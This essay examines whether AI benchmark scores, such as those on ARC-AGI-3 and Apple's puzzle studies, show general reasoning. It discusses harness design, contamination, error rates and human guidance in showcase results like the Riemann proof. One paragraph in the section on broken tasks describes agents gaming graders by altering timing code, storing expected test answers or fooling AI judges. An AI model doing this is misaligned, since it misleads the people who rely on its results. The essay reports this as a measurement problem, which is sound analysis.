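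The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory, often a wrong one, and stuck to it. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but didn't commit to it. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The test may have caused some of that indecision, since a model that loses its reasoning after every move has to decide again each time what kind of game it is playing.

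### How Astra writes down the rules

GPT-6 Astra did much better partly because it took better notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model developed a shorthand for each game to record the objects, the controls and its plan. In a game with parts that grow and shrink, one note reads "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)". It gives the squares to click to shorten the colour-9 part, to rotate, and to lengthen the colour-14 part. Another note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a three-step plan.

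These notes replace a picture of 4,096 squares with a line or two about what matters. They also turn an unfamiliar game into an ordinary planning task, because once the model has written down what each control does, it can work out the result of a sequence of moves without making them, which saves actions. Claude Opus 5 had already begun to do something similar in July, when it wrote equations for reflections.

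In a separate harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code, and it wrote programs for the same purpose. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for guards that move. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened, so the model could detect when one of its rules was wrong. Opus 4.7 had no such check when it won a level with a false theory.

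When Astra kept its reasoning and ran at its highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a frontier model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected agents to keep needing far more actions than people even after they could win.

Astra is much more expensive than the human testers. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid human testers about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they finished. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it is based only on the number of actions.

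### What the standard harness discards

OpenAI investigated after GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8%. It found two causes in the harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each action, though the model could still see its earlier moves and short notes. It also removed the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 squares, so even at one character per square the model could see at most 42 screens, fewer than some levels require.

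OpenAI changed both settings. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the context, so it doesn't have to work out the game again every turn. Compaction summarises old messages instead of deleting them, so a discovery from the first level can still be available in the sixth. On the public games, the two changes together raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to one-sixth of the previous amount.

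The foundation then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways, at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, history summarised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, more thinking mostly helps, because the model has to reconstruct the game on every turn from whatever notes it wrote. When it can keep its work, extra thinking makes almost no difference. At high effort, the run with OpenAI's settings, which let the model keep its work, also cost less than half as much as the standard run.

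Oddly, Astra does better with no reasoning than with a little when it uses the standard harness. A likely explanation is that with private reasoning turned off, the model thinks in its visible reply, which the harness carries over to the next turn. At low effort, some of that thinking moves into the private text and is lost. With private reasoning off, there should also be little reasoning to retain, so the jump from 35.2% to 96.7% in that row probably comes mostly from the better handling of old messages. The foundation has not published separate scores for each setting.

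### Harnesses built for particular games

Retained reasoning and compaction are general settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, and they contain no information about the games. Other harnesses help because their makers knew what the agent would face. In the extreme case, a harness that the foundation released scores 100% on the public games simply by replaying recorded human moves.

To measure the problem, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around a few public games, then tested those harnesses on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game, tr87, and 0% on another, bp35. Without the harness, it scored 0% on both. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes tr87 as known and bp35 as unfamiliar. The foundation concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to new games.

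Two games are weak evidence for that conclusion. The technical report lists three games the researchers worked from, and tr87 is not one of them. If they hadn't seen it, the harness worked on one new game and failed on another, bp35. People also found bp35 harder, finishing it in 2 of 14 attempts compared with 6 of 12 for tr87. But difficulty can't fully explain the failure, because at least ten people cleared six or more levels of bp35 and Opus cleared none.

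Later harnesses carry over better. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, which makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema reached about 99% on the public games. This figure is hard to compare with official scores because the researchers could study those games, and they used a stronger model to rerun games with poor scores and kept the better result.

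The best evidence comes from the foundation's contest, in which entrants' systems play 55 private games. Tufa Labs won with 72.6%. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release from the runner-up, reports that second place was 1.4 points behind and that an NVIDIA team came third with about 59%. These teams built their systems for ARC-AGI-3, but the systems worked on games the teams had never seen. Systems engineered for this kind of game can therefore adapt to new ones, but this doesn't show that they could learn an accounting program or a laboratory instrument.

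### Which number measures the model

The foundation argues that the standard harness supplies everything a model needs to win and treats all models alike. The model has to decide what to write down, as it would in any unfamiliar situation, and the foundation holds that a truly general system should be able to do this. The other settings keep private text that the foundation can't read, and each company implements them differently, so a higher score might reflect better summarising rather than better play.

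OpenAI replies that a test always measures the model together with its settings. It trains and sells its models to use their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes that reasoning tests something customers don't use. Chollet largely accepted this in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses designed for the benchmark but allowed general settings open to every customer, if testers report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both scores.

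The technology site TNW is more critical, objecting in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. This objection is weak when applied to general settings because, as TNW acknowledges, any developer can turn them on. But TNW is right to criticize a comparison that spread widely at Astra's launch, and that TNW had printed itself. News reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that same harness.

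The higher number better measures whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar environment. The human testers remembered why they had made each move. A person who forgot their reasons after every action and had only a few notes would also play worse, and that result would not show how well people learn. The standard score measures a narrower skill, how well a model chooses what to write down, which matters when an agent has to hand its work to another agent or a person.

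GPT-6 Astra is much better at these games than Sol under either setting, so the settings don't explain the progress between models. With the standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose by 55 points from Sol to Astra. With reasoning kept, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, and Astra scored 99.9% on the private ones.

### Whether the gain is general

Scores that rise this fast on a well-known benchmark may reflect practice on similar tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic could develop with the published format in mind. Anthropic has not explained how the model improved. Even without access to the private games, it could have trained the model on similar ones, rewarding it for exploring, finding rules and recovering from mistakes.

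Guanghan Ning tested this possibility with Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. If Opus 5 had become better at learning unfamiliar games in general, it should have improved greatly on Witness too. It scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common rules, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

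Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, because a model that states the hidden rules before acting is showing prior knowledge rather than adapting. Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that one familiar puzzle and one poor result prove little, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but by much less.

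The two positions are compatible. Practice with similar games probably explains a large part of Opus 5's lead, and a smaller part reflects a broader improvement. The ARC-AGI-3 result is still informative, because the private games' rules were new to the model and it had to find them by acting. But the practice makes the result weaker evidence about tasks other than games on a coloured grid. Ning's scores date from the summer, before GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show how much of Astra's far larger gain is general.

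OpenAI reports that Mollick had Sol play a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the end of Sol's training data, and that Sol won. Sol has also finished Pokémon FireRed, but this is weak evidence of adaptation because the game came out in 2004 and players have described every part of it.

Slay the Spire 2 is a sequel to a well-known game, and its cards state what they do, so a player can read most of the rules and borrow a strategy from the first game. This takes less exploration than an ARC-AGI-3 game, where Sol scored 38% at best. It is also closer to most office work, which usually comes with some documentation and resembles something the model has read about. Mollick's example is a single success, and we don't know whether other attempts failed, so it gives no success rate. A stricter test would change what familiar cards do and check whether the model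 follows the new text or keeps playing them the old way.

The foundation acknowledges that ARC-AGI-3 is also easier than many real situations in one important way. Its games always respond to an action in the same way, so pressing a key once can reveal a rule. Football results depend partly on chance, so an agent betting on them would need to see about 600 matches to tell a team with a 44% chance of winning from one with a 40% chance, and a Premier League season has 380. The agents in KellyBench had to decide whether their method was wrong or merely unlucky, and even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't show that an agent can do this.

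## The argument from test scores to general reasoning

Many people conclude from results such as GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 that AI agents can now reason across domains. Their argument has four premises:

1. High scores reflect ability at the tasks tested.
2. That ability comes from reasoning and not from recall.
3. The system did the reasoning, not the people around it.
4. The tasks represent the wider world.

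If all four premises are true, we should expect agents to cope with work that nobody has tested them on. A reader who rejects even one premise can doubt this conclusion while still believing every published score.

### Broken tasks, familiar questions and fooled graders

A score can be wrong because the test is faulty. Under30CEO reports that SemiAnalysis ran its own quality screen on another popular coding benchmark and flagged nearly half the tasks as broken.

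Broken tasks can raise or lower scores. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks are impossible and another 10 accept any answer. A model that can do 70% of the 80 working tasks scores 66%, and one that can do 95% of them scores 86%, so both look worse than they are. If all 20 broken tasks accepted any answer, the same models would score 76% and 96%. In both cases the gap between them shrinks from 25 points to 20.

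Contamination is harder to detect, but comparing old and new questions can reveal it. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest. People scored higher on the 2025 edition, which suggests that it was easier, but the models scored lower, possibly because more of the 2024 questions had been in their training data.

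Keeping a test private doesn't stop models from being trained on its format. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, believe this has happened with the first two ARC-AGI sets. A high score then reflects a real skill, but a narrower one than the test-makers wanted to measure.

Agents can also satisfy a grader without doing the task. An agent that has to make a program faster might change the code that times it, and one that has to pass a set of tests might store the expected answers. Better models may be better at finding such tricks, so a rising score can reflect both real progress and more skilful cheating. AI graders are easier to fool, as the AI judge of freelance projects was.

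The best reply is that some results are very hard to explain in any of these ways. The planning tasks in Corrêa and colleagues' study were new and strictly checked, and newer models still solved far more of them. The first premise therefore holds for tests with new tasks and strict checking. For many other tests, the score is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known case against the second premise is Apple's June 2025 study, in which Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles they could make harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty square, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their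 agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle was a version of Blocksworld.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the main experiments used 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on medium-difficulty puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. Close to that point, the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

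Two other findings suggested that the models were recalling solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues think this is probably because the web contains fewer examples of River Crossing. When they put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size.

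### Output limits and impossible crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the models' failures on the design of Apple's experiments. Some River Crossing puzzles had six or more pairs and a boat for three, which makes them unsolvable, but Apple counted models as failing when they didn't solve them. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short even when they could continue, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a program instead of a list of moves to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

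Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, and Apple's revised paper covers only River Crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs. His point about length is much weaker. By his own estimate of ten tokens per move, a solution to the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks needs about 2,550 tokens, a small fraction of the limit. Shojaee and colleagues add that, with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around the 40th of 255. Trying to save space would not explain an illegal move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found no truncated Tower of Hanoi answers from models given 30,000 tokens.

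The program also doesn't show whether the models can reason, because writing code for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise and a model could produce it from memory. It does show that the models had access to the right method, which they failed to carry out move by move.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, which removes the output limit, but the model still began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks. Yet it solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This version is easier than its size suggests, because one pair can ferry the others over one pair at a time, in 197 crossings. The model struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of crossings work. Size is therefore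 a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle needs, which weakens Apple's comparison between puzzles.

### What a sudden collapse means

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on nine puzzles of increasing difficulty. GPT-5 Pro gave valid solutions about 80% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%, and both did well on River Crossing at every level. But every model failed abruptly on some puzzles. GPT-5 Pro, the best overall, failed the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed.

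Utsho and colleagues assume that a model that really reasons should get worse gradually, while one that matches patterns should collapse. But by their own formula, a careful reasoner with a small, constant error rate would collapse too. If each move is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect solution of L moves is p^L. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so a model with p = 99.9% solves the puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve.

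People also make such errors. Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, welcomed Apple's paper in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), but conceded that many people go wrong with eight disks. Software engineer Sean Goedecke, quoted in Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, objects that the puzzles test the ability to follow an algorithm as a computer would more than the reasoning that mathematics needs. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* similarly complains that researchers often overlook a mundane explanation in favour of the grand hypothesis they set out to test.

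### A million moves without a mistake

If small errors cause the collapse, correcting them should prevent it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a model produced a single move, and the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the right move wins with probability:

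p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 99% and no voting, the system would have a 37% chance of getting through 100 moves. With k = 3, it would have a 34% chance of getting through all million moves, and with k = 4, a 99% chance. Fairly small models without extended reasoning were enough.

Voting works only when the right answer is the most common one. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that voting can fail on Checker Jumping, even with the winning strategy in the prompt. With single moves and voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle 96% of the time with 16 checkers a side and never with 15. The longer puzzle was easier because the shorter one contained a few positions where the model was usually wrong, which more votes could not correct. When the model wrote out eight moves at a time and the system combined overlapping attempts, it solved both sizes every time, and 17 a side 80% of the time.

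These errors don't look much like recall, because 15 checkers a side is no less familiar than 16. They don't look like a program's behaviour either, since a program that implements the strategy would work at any size. The difficult positions also differ between models, so they reflect each model's quirks rather than a limit that all language models share.

Changing how much a model can think while its stored knowledge stays the same gives more direct evidence of reasoning. On *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 0.3% of puzzles in one go without extended thinking and 27.3% with it. It solved 30% without extended thinking when it could check and correct its work. Pure recall wouldn't need the extra steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro also succeeded when researchers replaced every name in its planning tasks. Together, these findings make recall an implausible explanation for the best results.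 A model can still reason with methods it remembers, as people do, and it's still unclear how far it can get without a familiar method.

### Who found the proof

Meyerson and colleagues' system succeeded partly because people had decided what counted as a step. The same issue comes up with more celebrated results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026.

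The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step, and its correctness is not in doubt. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation behind Lean ran the checker and had "full confidence" in the result. The checker has several versions in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. However, the checker only verifies the steps and does not record who thought of them.

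Alpöge contributed a great deal. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* describes Alpöge as a prize-winning researcher who had named solving this problem as a life's ambition soon after graduating in 2014. According to Newsbricks' *Anthropic Claude Solved the 167-Year-Old Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge had prepared for years and first guided Claude towards an approach that resembled a simpler mathematical setting. Alpöge and Claude then worked together for months. A person had therefore chosen the problem and a promising direction, which no benchmark requires a model to do.

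Claude also contributed more than calculation. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports, for example, that Alpöge credits it with choosing the length of a chain of theta lifts (a way of carrying information between different families of functions). Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and admitted to a limited grasp of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. Someone who hasn't mastered part of a proof can hardly have dictated that part. So the third premise is right about much of the later work, but the proof is not evidence that Claude could have found it alone.

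Nearly all of this comes from Alpöge's own short account, and Anthropic declined to comment to Hindustan Times. A fairer test of Claude's independence would give the same model only the problem statement and see how far it gets. Developers will soon lose the chance to run that test, because later models may have been trained on the proof.

### An enzyme and ten theorems

Outsiders know even less about how much people guided Anthropic's biology result. In September 2026 the company said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, formerly a doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He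 did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. Two groups searching for similar systems could also find the same thing independently. The full instructions to the agents would help show how much people steered them. Even if the agents worked alone, the function of the system they found was still unknown in early October, so the discovery is less complete than the comparison with CRISPR implies.

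People also decide which results the public sees. In July, OpenAI released proofs for ten mathematical problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade, and said each had cost under $2,000. Willison (2026) points out that the company did not say how many other problems it had tried. If it spent $2,000 on each of 200 problems and solved ten, it spent $40,000 per proof and succeeded 5% of the time. The failures would not make the ten proofs any less correct, but a reader who sees only the successes will overestimate the chance of solving another problem.

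Benchmarks avoid most of these problems because testers fix the tasks in advance, report failures and give no hints during a run. Benchmark results are therefore better evidence of independent reasoning than the showcases, though the tasks are usually easier. People still write the software around the model, which was the subject of the dispute over ARC-AGI-3's harness.

### Tasks that are easy to turn into tests

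The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. A task is easy to turn into a test if it happens on a computer, takes hours instead of months, comes with all the necessary information and has an answer that a program can check. Software and mathematics fit this description well. Calming an angry customer, training a new colleague or deciding whether to close a factory is harder to test, because the outcome depends on other people or takes years to become clear.

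The same features make a task suitable for training. Chollet and colleagues argue that AI can reliably automate a task if the training data cover the necessary knowledge and the result can be verified. Benchmarks with automatic graders also need verifiable results, so they contain too many of the tasks at which models are likely to be best.

The share of tasks that a program can check can have a large effect on an agent's average score. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks that a program can check and 30% of other tasks. It would score 75% on a benchmark in which 90% of the tasks can be checked this way. If only 30% of real work can be, the agent would succeed on 45% of real work.

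Cost also limits which fields are tested. Chollet and colleagues note that collecting knowledge and building checkers is expensive, so developers start where the results are most valuable. Nobody can tell from the resulting tests how agents would do in the fields left out.

Scores in different fields tend to rise together, so defenders of the premise can argue that a model that leads in the tested fields probably does well elsewhere. But that correlation comes only from fields with tests, and it could exist without any shared skill. Projects with no fixed answer are better evidence. Mollick's trials included a business plan and a literature course, and Fable 5.2 did much of both well. The trials suggest that ability extends to work that programs can't grade, but becomes less reliable there.

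Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, which involves guests who change their minds and a couple who may not know what they want. The comparison is speculative, but it identifies the right gap in the evidence, because a proof in Lean doesn't show how an agent would handle people like these.

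### Who thinks AGI has arrived

OpenAI's Greg Brockman has stated the optimistic conclusion as "Welcome to the AGI era." Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also said AGI has been achieved. Alberto complains that AI companies now define AGI in economic terms, such as doing 80% of an average office worker's job. Anyone who concludes from test scores that AGI has been achieved must accept all four premises. The fourth matters most because an office worker's job includes much that the tests leave out.

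Mollick does not quite reach the same conclusion. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs, so he needs only a much weaker version of the fourth premise. Even so, he calls Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He now attributes this to weaknesses that are harder to describe, such as lapses of taste, rather than to simple errors or invented facts.

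Chollet and his colleagues at ARC Prize dispute the second premise as well as the fourth. In January 2026 they accepted that models had some ability to solve new problems, but argued that the models' reasoning depends on their knowledge in a way that human reasoning doesn't. The Riemann proof fits this view better than one might expect, because mathematics has a huge literature and Lean can check the proof. The perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to reconcile with it, because the private games had new rules, although practice on similar games may have helped.

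Chollet's test for AGI is whether people can still invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. In January he said that they could, and ARC-AGI-3 was his main candidate for such a task. It no longer qualifies, but the foundation is working on a successor. If frontier models fail the successor, he can fairly say that ARC-AGI-3 measured something narrower than general intelligence.

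Alberto argued similarly in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, that there is no AGI until models have mastered every version of ARC-AGI. He contrasted Sol's score with those of people, who he said "reliably" score above 90%, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester scores 48% on the public games. Alberto noticed that Sol usually understood a game but then failed to plan or remember well enough to get through it, and he predicted that better scaffolding would raise the score. Retaining the model's reasoning and summarizing old messages later did raise it.

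Marcus has rejected the conclusion most firmly. In 2025 he took Apple's results to mean that models like Claude and o3 had only a remote chance of reaching AGI, denying the second premise. Later results on the same puzzles have weakened that argument, although they came from newer models and, in some cases, from systems built around those models. His objection to METR's chart, that succeeding half the time is a low bar, is about reliability. A model could reason well and still be unreliable, so this objection would stand even if he changed his mind about Apple's puzzles.
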